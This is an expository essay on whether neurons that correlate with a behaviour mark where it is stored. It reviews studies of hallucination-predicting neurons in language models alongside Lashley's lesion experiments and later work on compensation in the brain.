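# Whether neurons that correlate with a model's behaviour show where it is stored: evidence from language models and brain lesions

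## What it means to say where a behaviour is stored

Localization of function means assigning a behaviour or ability to a particular part of the system that produces it. Nineteenth-century neurologists inferred what a brain region did from what patients lost when an injury destroyed it. Researchers now apply the same kind of reasoning to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They can record every internal value of a network while it answers questions, find the few components whose values differ between true and false answers, and conclude that the fault is located in those components. For instance, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning plausible but false.

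The inference from such a finding to a location usually runs like this:

1. The activity of these neurons predicts the behaviour.
2. So these neurons help to cause it.
3. So the behaviour is stored in them.
4. So removing them removes the behaviour.

Showing that a group of neurons stores a behaviour takes more evidence than showing that it predicts or causes the behaviour. Prediction needs only a statistical association that holds on new examples. To show causation, someone has to change the neurons, leave everything else alone, and see the behaviour change. To show storage, there must also be some reason to think that what the behaviour depends on lies inside the group and not equally outside it. Even then, removing the group will eliminate the behaviour only if nothing else can produce it, either already or after a period of adjustment. Removing a part can also eliminate behaviours that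 the part does not store, as when unplugging the power cable stops everything a model does.

People move from the top of the list to the bottom by making the *localizationist assumption*, which holds that a behaviour has a bounded place in the system and that its strongest correlates mark that place. A *correlate* here is any neuron or group of neurons whose activity predicts the behaviour, whether or not that activity helps produce the behaviour. Neuroscientists have tested this assumption for about a century. Karl Lashley, for example, cut into the brains of rats to look for where their memories were stored.

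### Neurons, activations and weights

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare it to an addressable memory. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and writes the result back. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. The neurons are in the feed-forward layers, which work on one token at a time.

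A neuron has a fixed set of reading weights, *r*, and a fixed set of writing weights, *w*. It multiplies the stream *x* by the reading weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*. The result is a single number, *a* = *f*(*r* · *x*), called the neuron's *activation* at that token. The neuron then adds *a* × *w* to the output of its layer. (Many current models add a second set of reading weights that acts as a gate, but this doesn't affect the point here.) Gao and colleagues measure how much a neuron matters at a given moment by dividing the size of its contribution by the size of the whole layer's output. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers.

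Activations change from token to token and are gone when the run ends. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the question. "Stored" therefore most naturally refers to weights, because anything a model retains between conversations, without notes to consult, has to be in them. An activation shows that something is in use at the moment, which is easily mistaken for evidence of where it is stored. Gao and colleagues recorded activations but concluded that "a compact subset of model parameters" (weights) carries information about hallucination.

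A network can represent more features than it has neurons, where a feature is some property of the text such as "this is French". It does so by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*. Suppose two neurons represent three features. Feature 1 sets the pair of activations to (1, 0), feature 2 to (−0.5, 0.87), and feature 3 to (−0.5, −0.87). The three directions lie 120 degrees apart, and the first neuron takes part in all of them. Setting that neuron to zero removes feature 1 but leaves features 2 and 3 at about three quarters of their strength. Millière and Buckner note that superposition causes some interference between features. It also makes behaviours harder to locate, because a neuron may correlate with a behaviour without being reserved for it, and a behaviour that is compact when described as one direction may look scattered when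 described neuron by neuron.

### Reading, removing and switching on

Researchers usually find correlates with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a behaviour from a model's activations. They run the model on many questions, label the answers true or false, and fit the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two. If the fit penalizes nonzero weights, most weights become zero, and the few neurons that remain are called "the neurons" for that behaviour. But when several neurons rise and fall together, any one of them can predict the behaviour for the group, so the penalized fit keeps an arbitrary one. Cavus and colleagues base much of their criticism on this weakness.

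Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment could recover the word they spell from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses it.

Researchers test whether a component is in use by removing it. In a network this is called *ablation*, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the counterpart of lesion studies in neuroscience. A *lesion* permanently destroys brain tissue, while an *inactivation* silences it temporarily with a drug, cooling, light or an engineered receptor. Ablating an artificial neuron means replacing its value, because the network's arithmetic still needs a number there. Common replacements are zero, the neuron's average over many texts, or its value on another input. If a neuron's value is 5 on the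 question being studied, 3 on average and 4 on a different question, these ablations reduce it by 5, 2 and 1 respectively.

Replacing a neuron's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value from another input tests different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for most components. If a neuron's activation stays near 3 on all text, and later layers have adapted to that during training, setting it to zero can disrupt much that is unrelated to the behaviour under study. The average is less disruptive but may be a value that never occurs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always fall on a circle, so that their average is the centre, where no activation falls. A value from another input does occur naturally,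 but it tests only what differs between the inputs. Replacing activations from a sentence about Angela Merkel's country with those from a sentence about Joe Biden's will reveal the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that make the answer a country. A report that a behaviour survived ablation is therefore incomplete unless it states the replacement value. Geiger and colleagues also observe that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

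A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if activating it alone produces the behaviour. Removing a part tests necessity and activating it tests sufficiency, but neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If an output requires two parts together, removing either one abolishes the output, but restoring only one of them to a broken run doesn't bring it back. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but removing one has no effect. A search that only removes parts will therefore miss those that can substitute for each other, and a search that only restores parts will miss those that work in combination.

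Sufficiency is a poor guide to storage for another reason. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring the last neuron in the chain is enough to bring the word back, much as an electric shock to the biceps is enough to bend an arm, because that neuron's value already contains the result of all the earlier steps.

### Three senses of "localized"

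A behaviour may be called localized because it is *readable* from a few units, meaning that a probe can predict it from those units alone. It may instead be *changeable* through a few units, meaning that ablating or amplifying them alters the behaviour and little else. Or it may be *editable* through a few parameters, meaning that a lasting change to a small set of weights alters the behaviour and leaves the rest unchanged. Each claim needs a number for "few" and a comparison with equally small groups chosen elsewhere.

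None of these implies another. The pond's ripples can be read, but changing them has no effect that anyone cares about. Conversely, a unit whose activation is the same on every input can't be used to predict anything, but removing it may ruin all the computation downstream.

Changing a behaviour by overwriting activations for one run also gives little evidence about which weights to edit to change it permanently, because those activations may carry a result that earlier layers computed. Mueller cites evidence from factual knowledge that the components with the largest causal effect are not the best places to edit. An edit can also work without changing the source of the behaviour. Altering a few weights near the output could block a particular word while leaving the knowledge behind it intact and as readable by a probe as before. Those weights need not have predicted or controlled anything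 of interest before the edit.

### A worked example

A made-up system with three units shows how much correlation and removal can mislead when used together. The system produces its output whenever unit A or unit C is active. Unit D copies the output after it is produced, and nothing reads from D. Over 100 inputs, A and C are both active on 46, A alone on 2, C alone on 2, and neither on the remaining 50, so the output appears 50 times.

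| Unit | Correlation with the output | Outputs left after removal (of 50) | Outputs gained by switching it on where there was none (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 48 | 50 |
| C | 0.96 | 48 | 50 |
| D | 1.00 | 50 | 0 |
| A and C together | 1.00 (at least one active) | 0 | 50 |

D correlates with the output better than any other unit in the system but has no effect on it. A causes the output on 48 of the 50 inputs, but removing it eliminates the output on only two of them, a 4% loss that an experimenter might well attribute to noise. The same is true of C. Anyone who removed the three units one at a time would conclude that the output depends on none of them, and would be wrong about A and C.

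Philosophers call this situation *overdetermination*. In the standard example, which Mueller uses, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown. Removing units in pairs would reveal this kind of redundancy, but Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons, and a redundant group can have more than two members. Mueller's more practical advice is to inject activity as well as remove it. The last column of the table identifies both A and C, and rules out D.

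C is even harder to find if it stays inactive while A works and takes over only when A fails. It then correlates with nothing in the intact system, so no probe will find it, and it shows up only after someone removes A. Researchers have documented such backups in language models. But in 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of exact overdetermination in a large model, and remarked that parallel causes in networks tend to add up, so each has a measurable effect. The table therefore shows an extreme case, and real ablations will more often understate a component's role than miss it altogether.

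### When the behaviour survives

When a researcher removes a part that seemed to contribute to a behaviour, the behaviour may persist, or it may fail and then return. The general term for both outcomes is *compensation*, which can have at least four different explanations.

There may have been a *redundant route*, another part that could already support the behaviour before any damage. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, describe an example from hearing. The full loss of sound localization once attributed to the primary auditory cortex appears only when researchers also silence a neighbouring area. Human brain mapping has a broader principle, degeneracy, which holds that different systems can produce the same behaviour. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how this principle unsettled the field, because researchers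 had to consider that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behaviour.

Removing a part can also disrupt a behaviour that the part never produced, by disturbing a neighbouring part that does produce it. Neurologists call this disturbance diaschisis, which *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* defines as lost or depressed function in regions that are intact but connected to a damaged one. The idea goes back to Constantin von Monakow in the early twentieth century. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* presents his account, in which function returns passively after less severe injuries as the effect wears off. Neuroscientists call a part *permissive* if it only keeps its neighbours working, and *instructive* if it supplies information that the task requires.

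The third possibility is *new learning*, in which another part acquires, with practice, an ability it lacked. This can happen in an animal or in a network retrained after the damage. It cannot happen in a language model whose weights stay frozen after the ablation, so whatever keeps a behaviour going must have been available beforehand.

Finally, there may be a *change of strategy*, where the score recovers because the subject now does something else. Animals trained to tell rising from falling tones do badly without auditory cortex if both sweeps cover the same frequencies. Slonina and colleagues report that the impairment is mild if the sweeps overlap only in part, since the animal can then use the first and last pitches instead of following the direction. Whether this counts as the same behaviour depends on how one defines the task. Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026), in *How deep is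 your recovery?*, consider stroke patients who still cannot extend the elbow but have recovered the use of the hand to reach for a glass, because they lean the whole trunk forward.

Only some compensation is *migration*, meaning that control of the behaviour has been shown to pass to another identified place. New learning can qualify, and so can a backup that takes over. A neighbouring part that returns to normal does not qualify, because the behaviour was there all along, and a new strategy may not restore the old ability. New activity elsewhere is not enough either. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. Previously quiet cells in the same region became active, but the animals lost their preference for the place, so the replacement cells did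 not carry the behaviour.

Telling the explanations apart takes more than one removal. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex. Brief silencing, on a third of trials, badly impaired detection. The experimenters then silenced the cortex throughout each daily session for six days, and by the first full day the mice were detecting patterns about as well as they normally did. When brief silencing resumed, the impairment returned. It should not have returned if a neighbouring region had learned to work without its usual input, or if the mice had permanently relearned the task. The neighbour's adjustment did not simply lapse overnight either, because performance would then have dipped at the start of every session, and it did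 not. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex is the default route and that other regions can substitute for it.

The silencing reduced average firing by about three quarters, and the remaining activity may have helped. But mice whose visual cortex the same team had destroyed also recovered much, though not all, of their sensitivity within about a week. The experiments did not establish which region compensated for the missing cortex, so they are good evidence of compensation but not yet of migration.

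## Neurons that predict hallucination in language models

Gao and colleagues could predict a model's false answers from a small group of neurons, which they named *H-Neurons*. They argued that these neurons make models too eager to please and that they form during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Four other teams have since repeated or extended parts of the work. All could predict false answers from neuron activity, but they disagree about whether the chosen neurons are special and whether changing them makes a model more truthful.

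### From answers to neurons

Gao and colleagues studied six open models, ranging in size from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.3 70B. Their questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They put each question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and kept only the questions that it answered correctly all ten times or falsely all ten times. They left out questions that the model declined to answer. They ended up with 1,000 questions of each kind. Another model, GPT-4o, then marked the words in each response that contained the answer, because a phrase such as "The answer is" is neither true nor false.

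Gao and colleagues then scored each neuron at each token with the measure described earlier, its contribution relative to the layer's output. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and writing weights of length 0.5 writes a vector of length 1. If the layer's output has length 50, the neuron scores 0.02. They averaged these scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens.

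They then fitted a logistic regression as a probe. It gives each neuron *j* a weight *θ*<sub>*j*</sub> and converts the weighted sum of the scores into a probability that the answer is false. Only the answer tokens of false responses counted as positive examples. The answer tokens of true responses and all non-answer tokens counted as negative ones, so a neuron that is active in every answer, or in all text, would get no weight. The fit minimises the prediction error plus an *L1 penalty*, *λ*(|*θ*<sub>1</sub>| + |*θ*<sub>2</sub>| + …), which drives most weights to exactly zero. The H-Neurons are those with positive weights, meaning that they contribute more when the answer is false. These neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand, and there were about 35 of them in Gemma 3 4B.

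The size of the group depends on *λ*. Gao and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the highest sum of two scores: the classifier's accuracy, and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They used the second score to exclude neurons that the model needs for all tasks. But it also favours groups that can be suppressed without much harm to the model's performance, so the selection method partly explains why suppressing H-Neurons does little general damage.

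### How well they predict

Gao and colleagues tested one response per question, with equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the H-Neuron classifier was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a classifier built on the same number of random neurons. The advantage was about as large on biomedical questions (75.5% against 59.4%), although the H-Neuron classifier was trained only on trivia. It also did better on questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with an invented name, except with Llama 3.1 8B. There it scored 43.1%, which was worse than both guessing and the 50.6% from random neurons.

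On TriviaQA, the random neurons predicted hallucinations better than chance in all six models, with accuracies from 56% to 68%, even though there were so few of them. This suggests that some sign of a coming error can be found almost anywhere in the network.

The classifier could also be detecting that a subject is unfamiliar to the model, rather than the model's decision to answer anyway. The true and false answers in its training data came from different questions. Questions that the model got right ten times out of ten were probably about things common in its training text, and those it got wrong ten times out of ten were probably about obscure things. A classifier that detected only unfamiliarity would still be useful, but "hallucination neurons" would be the wrong name for the neurons it uses.

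### Turning the neurons up and down

To test for causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. They expected this to affect more than facts. Their hypothesis was that hallucination is one form of *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. They measured it in four ways:

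- how often the model accepts a false premise, as in a question about a cat's feathers
- how often it adopts false information from a passage in the prompt
- how often it abandons a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- how often it helps with a harmful request

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four, and more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. Some of the curves fell over part of the range. In Gemma 3 4B, the tendency to abandon correct answers rose and then fell.

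None of these tests measures how often a model gives a false answer to an ordinary factual question. The main causal result is therefore about over-compliance, and it applies to hallucination only if the two share a mechanism. Gao and colleagues also don't describe comparing the effect of scaling these neurons with that of scaling an equal number of random ones, although they made a comparison with random neurons for detection. Tripling the activations of some other group might also make a model worse at refusing, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in over-compliance is due to these neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

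Gao and colleagues also use prediction to argue that H-Neurons originate in pre-training. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to respond to requests. They took the classifiers they had fitted to the tuned models and applied them unchanged to the versions from before tuning. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers beat chance in all six models, and exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Instruction tuning had also changed the weights of H-Neurons less than those of most other neurons. These results are good evidence that the neurons' correlation with hallucination predates instruction tuning. The scaling experiments used the tuned models, so they don't show whether the neurons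 already promote compliance before tuning.

### Why a sparse fit picks arbitrarily

The L1 penalty makes it hard to infer a location from the neurons the classifier selects. Suppose two neurons always make the same contribution, *x*, and the best prediction needs a total of 2*x*. The classifier can give them weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Its predictions and the penalty will be the same in each case, because the weights always add up to 2.

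If the first neuron's contribution happens to be 1% larger in the sample, the fit can reach 2*x* with the smallest L1 penalty by giving the first neuron a weight of 1.98 and the second a weight of zero. In another sample the second neuron might contribute 1% more, and the fit would then drop the first one. An *L2 penalty* instead adds up the squares of the weights. It is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so the fit gives the two neurons almost equal weights whichever contributes slightly more.

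Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the lasso and ridge penalties so that strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave a model together. With the lasso penalty alone, a fit may keep one of two correlated neurons and drop the other. This matters for location because two neurons with the same activity can write to different places, and the model's answer may depend on the neuron that the fit dropped.

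### Whether the same neurons come up again

Cavus and colleagues checked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, and proposed five diagnostics for any claim of this kind. The first three are to look for close correlates outside the selected group, to repeat the selection on resampled data, and to compare the selection with the top-ranked neurons under an L2 penalty. The fourth compares the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random neurons from the same layers, and the fifth compares the groups selected from different datasets and models.

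In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the group. Such correlations are expected under superposition, since each feature involves many neurons. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, and with some 348,000 candidates, almost any neuron may correlate this strongly with another. It is likely that other neurons could substitute for the selected ones, but the result doesn't show that they would predict hallucination equally well.

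Refitting gives more direct evidence. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and selected neurons again, the average overlap between selections was 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the questions. Overlap is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either, so two selections of ten that share six score 6/14, or 0.43. The L2 ranking agreed even less, placing one of ten L1 neurons among its own top ten for trivia, two of eight for biomedical questions, and none of four for a third set. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found an average overlap of 0.467 across five other models when they changed only the random seed.

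These overlaps are far above chance, since two groups of ten neurons drawn at random from Gemma would almost never share a member. But they are too low to support the claim that the behaviour is only in these neurons. Cavus and colleagues also found four neurons that were in both the trivia and biomedical groups, and one of these, in layer 16, appeared again in MedGemma. The fit seems to select from a limited pool of related neurons, some more often than others.

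Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, varied the number of neurons available to a probe to examine how large the pool of predictive neurons might be. They tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, using the neurons of a single layer. Neurons chosen for their individual predictive power had a clear advantage over random ones only in groups smaller than about 50. By about 300 neurons, random groups from the same layer did as well. In Llama, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.863 for the best probe and 0.815 for a probe that used the whole layer.

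A few dozen well-chosen neurons can predict hallucination, and so can a few hundred chosen at random. These findings don't contradict each other, because the groups Gao and colleagues used were small enough for careful choice to matter. But if any few hundred neurons can predict hallucination, the success of a particular few dozen is weak evidence that the behaviour is located in them.

The redundancy may be less dramatic than it looks from the figures. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four sets of questions with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, hallucinated on 74% of one set and 5% of another. Based on their counts, a probe that only recognized which set a question came from would score about 0.77 for Meditron, and the best probe scored 0.796. Three hundred random neurons could plausibly tell one kind of exam question from another. Within the two largest sets,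 Meditron's probes scored only 0.58 and 0.61. Llama's results are better evidence, because its probes scored between 0.79 and 0.97 within each set.

### Other subjects and other kinds of error

If a few neurons were the source of hallucination in general, a classifier trained on one subject should work on another. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this with general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code, in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. They transferred somewhat better between law and science, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. One explanation Vaddi and Vaddi offer is that H-Neurons are knowledge neurons, which earlier researchers linked to particular facts, observed when recall fails.

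But Cavus and colleagues found that a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than it scored on trivia. Gao and colleagues had seen similar transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi's results most likely differ because they changed the task along with the subject. Their trivia questions asked for an answer in the model's own words, while the financial items asked whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral, and the code items asked whether a program had a security flaw. Wrong answers to the financial and code items are classification errors, which hardly count as hallucinations in the sense of made-up facts.

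Some of their most striking results are also fragile. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far below chance, which they take as a sign of opposing mechanisms. But that classifier scored only 0.563 on code, and the moral test had 66 examples. The study does establish that no single weighting of neurons detects every kind of wrong answer.

Classifiers can also transfer between sets of questions that yield entirely different neurons. In Gemma, the neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected using biomedical questions did not overlap with those they selected using NQ-Open, a set of general questions. Even so, the NQ-Open classifier scored 0.809 on the biomedical questions. This is consistent with many neurons carrying the same signal, so that it can be detected from different small groups of them.

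### Detecting without controlling

The evidence that changing these neurons changes the rate of factual error is much weaker than the evidence for detection. Cavus and colleagues report that their interventions confirm the original causal claim. They scaled the selected neurons in two models and measured the share of correct answers, as follows.

| Model and questions | Selected neurons suppressed | No change | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons, same layers |
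|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point, or five questions in 500. Cavus and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.001 for suppression compared with no change at all, but they don't report a test against random neurons, which the claim requires. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy more (up by 1.8 points) than suppressing the selected ones did (down by 0.9).

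If the neurons promote false answers, suppressing them should make the models more accurate, but it made both less accurate. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, as one would expect if any disturbance does slight harm.

There are two possible ways to reconcile this with the original claim. Cavus and colleagues counted every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights, so the later study's groups may include neurons that are more active when the answer is true. The scoring also treated refusals as wrong answers. If suppression made the model more likely to say it didn't know, as the over-compliance hypothesis predicts, its accuracy would fall whenever it declined a question it would otherwise have got right. The table's results are also consistent with general damage, which Cavus and colleagues say they have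 not ruled out. They are some evidence that the neurons affect answers, but very little evidence that they control hallucination.

Two other teams found no reliable effect on factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, on 200 new questions per subject, and the rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points. Tripling the activations had no larger effect. Vankadaru and colleagues tried *steering*, or pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it answers. They targeted the neurons with the highest contributions, the main direction of variation in the layer, and the direction from the average true answer to the average false one. Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.0096. Stronger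 steering did not help, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over controls.

Several of those 16 tests included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they had little chance of finding an effect. The pooled interval, which is more informative, is compatible with a small real effect of up to about one percentage point, but not with a group of neurons that could be used to substantially correct a model. The interval covers only changes to one layer at a time, so an intervention across many layers might do better.

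In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that suppression can reduce factual errors. They had Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, produce references to computer science papers from memory, and checked each title, author list, year, venue and identifier against a database of publications. Because a single L1 fit can select neurons arbitrarily, they fitted an elastic net to each of 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. This left between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of the reference. When they shuffled the true and false labels, no neuron met this threshold.

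Suppressing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Suppressing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Both improvements are larger than any effect other teams have found on factual accuracy.

Suppressing the neurons for years and venues, however, made those parts less accurate, and suppressing those for identifiers made almost no difference. Each condition involved about 100 references, so the gain in titles amounts to six or seven references. Suppressing random neurons also had an unusually large effect. It lowered accuracy by 16 points, although it removed at most one neuron in several thousand. In the other studies, random neurons changed accuracy by less than two points. If a few of the random neurons here were vital to the model, the comparison overstates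 the benefit of suppressing the chosen ones. Over all five parts of the reference, the advantage over random neurons had a *p*-value of 0.062.

Chen and colleagues rely more on amplification. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct author lists to zero and correct identifiers to 2.4%. That looks more like a general failure of recall than a specific increase in false titles. They also did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

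### The case for the original study

Gao and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms, but their detection result has replicated well. Despite their doubts about transfer, Vaddi and Vaddi obtained an average AUROC of 0.861 on TriviaQA across five models, three of which were not in the original study.

The failed attempts at control also tested a different behaviour. None of the later teams repeated the four over-compliance tests, as Vaddi and Vaddi note about their own result. In five of their six subjects the model had to choose from fixed options, so it could have become less compliant, as Gao and colleagues predicted, without any change in its score.

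Differences in model size are a weaker defence of the original finding. The later teams worked mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, while the original study went up to 70 billion. But Gao and colleagues found that smaller models respond more strongly to scaling, so an effect should have been easier to find in them.

The over-compliance result mainly lacks controls. A controlled experiment would repeat the four tests while scaling the H-Neurons, then an equal number of random neurons, and then an equal number of the H-Neurons' close correlates. Cavus and colleagues propose the comparison with correlates but have not yet carried it out. If the correlates raised compliance just as much, the H-Neurons would be one sample from a larger set of neurons that all have the same effect. Suppressing the H-Neurons and their correlates together would also show whether the correlates had sustained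 the behaviour when only the H-Neurons were suppressed.

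## The search for the memory trace in the cortex

The American psychologist Karl Lashley looked for memory in the brain by removing larger and larger parts of it to see when a behaviour failed. Behaviourists of his time held that learning a habit forms particular connections between a stimulus and a response. Richard F. Thompson writes in *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* that Lashley inferred these connections must be in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Lashley called the physical trace of a memory an *engram*, a term he took from the German zoologist Richard Semon.

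Lashley's first results went against the idea. He trained rats on a maze and another simple task, and his colleague Shepherd Franz operated on them. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, they reported little evidence of localization in two 1917 papers. Lashley then learned the surgery himself and spent three decades on larger experiments.

### A visual habit

Lashley (1926), in *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, trained 49 healthy rats to enter a lit compartment and avoid a dark one. The rats had ten trials a day until they made no mistakes in thirty consecutive trials, which took 128 trials on average. When tested a week later, they made an average of 1.4 errors. Lashley then burned away part of the rear third of the cortex, which contains the visual area, on both sides of the brain. The lesions destroyed between 1.5% and 31.9% of the whole cortex.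 After another week, the rats needed 45 trials on average to relearn the habit. Rats with small lesions often remembered it perfectly, while some with large lesions had to relearn it almost from the beginning. The rank correlation between lesion size and number of errors was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the rats in the same order.

Another 48 rats had the operation before training. They learned in 122 trials, no slower than healthy rats, and the size of the lesion barely correlated with errors (0.09). This argues against the possibility that the lesions had simply made the rats blind, since blindness would have hindered new learning as much as memory. Lashley also considered diaschisis, the temporary disturbance of intact regions described earlier. He gave ten more rats two weeks to recover instead of one, and they remembered no better than rats with lesions of similar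 size that had waited a week.

In earlier experiments the habit had survived separate lesions to the front, side and upper parts of the cortex. Lashley therefore wrote in 1926 that "the mnemonic trace or engram has a definite localization", which is hard to reconcile with his later reputation. However, two rats lost the habit after he destroyed nearly everything in front of the visual region and left that region intact.

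Within the rear third, he found no spot that mattered more than the rest. Seven rats did very badly after surgery, and the only tissue that all seven had lost was a small patch near the top. But seven others had lost the same patch and made no more than two errors. He also overlaid the lesions of the 21 rats that made five errors or fewer. Between them, these rats had lost almost every part of the region.

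Lashley drew two principles from this:

- *Equipotentiality* means that any part of a functional area can do the work of the whole, provided that enough of the area remains.
- *Mass action* means that the efficiency of the habit depends on how much of the area remains, whichever part it is. Lashley supposed that the parts reinforce one another.

In 1926 both principles applied within a region he had already located. The overlaid lesions are also weaker evidence than he thought. They show that no single spot is necessary, but the same was true of the units in the three-unit system described earlier, where only two of the three contributed. Many of the lesions differed between the left and right sides, so a rat could have lost an important spot on one side and relied on the matching spot on the other.

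The effect of the lesion depended on whether it came before or after the rats learned the habit. A researcher who tested only new learning would have concluded that the visual cortex has nothing to do with the habit, although tests of memory alone might have made it seem indispensable. In an intact rat the habit depends on the visual cortex, but other tissue can acquire it. The mice of Quintana and colleagues could detect patterns again after a day or so without a working visual cortex, so they seem to have had a substitute nearly ready. Lashley's rats with large lesions had to learn the habit again. He guessed that the visual cortex normally stops other areas from taking up the habit, but he did not identify those areas, so his result is evidence of new learning but does not yet establish migration.

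### Mazes

Lashley is better known for his maze experiments, in which a hungry rat had to find its way to food past a number of dead ends. His 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, reported experiments with lesions all over the cortex. The correlation between lesion size and errors in learning was 0.86 for a maze with eight dead ends, 0.65 for one with three and 0.30 for one with a single dead end. Thompson summarizes the book as finding that the size of a lesion was critical, particularly in difficult mazes, and that its location was unimportant.

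In 1933 Lashley and Wiley, in a later part of *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, repeated the work with 127 operated rats and 60 healthy ones. They first trained each rat on a maze with 4, 8, 12 or 16 dead ends, and then trained almost all of them on the same final maze, which had eight. The lesions removed between 1% and 65% of the cortex. Depending on the maze and the group, the correlation between lesion size and errors was between 0.57 and 0.80. The averages on the final maze rose steeply:

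| Cortex removed | None | Under 10% | 10–19% | 20–29% | 30–39% | 40–49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors | 33 | 53 | 143 | 293 | 449 | 964 |

Lashley and Wiley fitted these data with the curve *E* = 38.39 × *e*<sup>0.0698*L*</sup>, where *E* is the number of errors and *L* the percentage of cortex removed. Since *e*<sup>0.698</sup> is about 2, removing each further tenth of the cortex roughly doubled the errors. There was no threshold below which a lesion did no harm.

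These rats all learned the maze after surgery, so the tissue that Lashley and Wiley removed held no memory of it. The strong correlations therefore concern the ability to learn mazes and don't directly show where a learned maze is stored. Testing where it is stored requires making the lesion after the rat has learned the maze. When Lashley did this in 1929, the correlation was 0.51 for the maze with eight dead ends and zero for the maze with one.

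Lashley summed up 33 years of work in a 1950 paper, "In Search of the Engram", where he joked that the evidence sometimes made him feel that "learning is just not possible". According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), his two main conclusions were that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex rather than localized, and that memory traces are not isolated cortical connections between inputs and outputs. Later writers often drop the words "within functional areas" and credit him with the view that memories are spread over the whole cortex.

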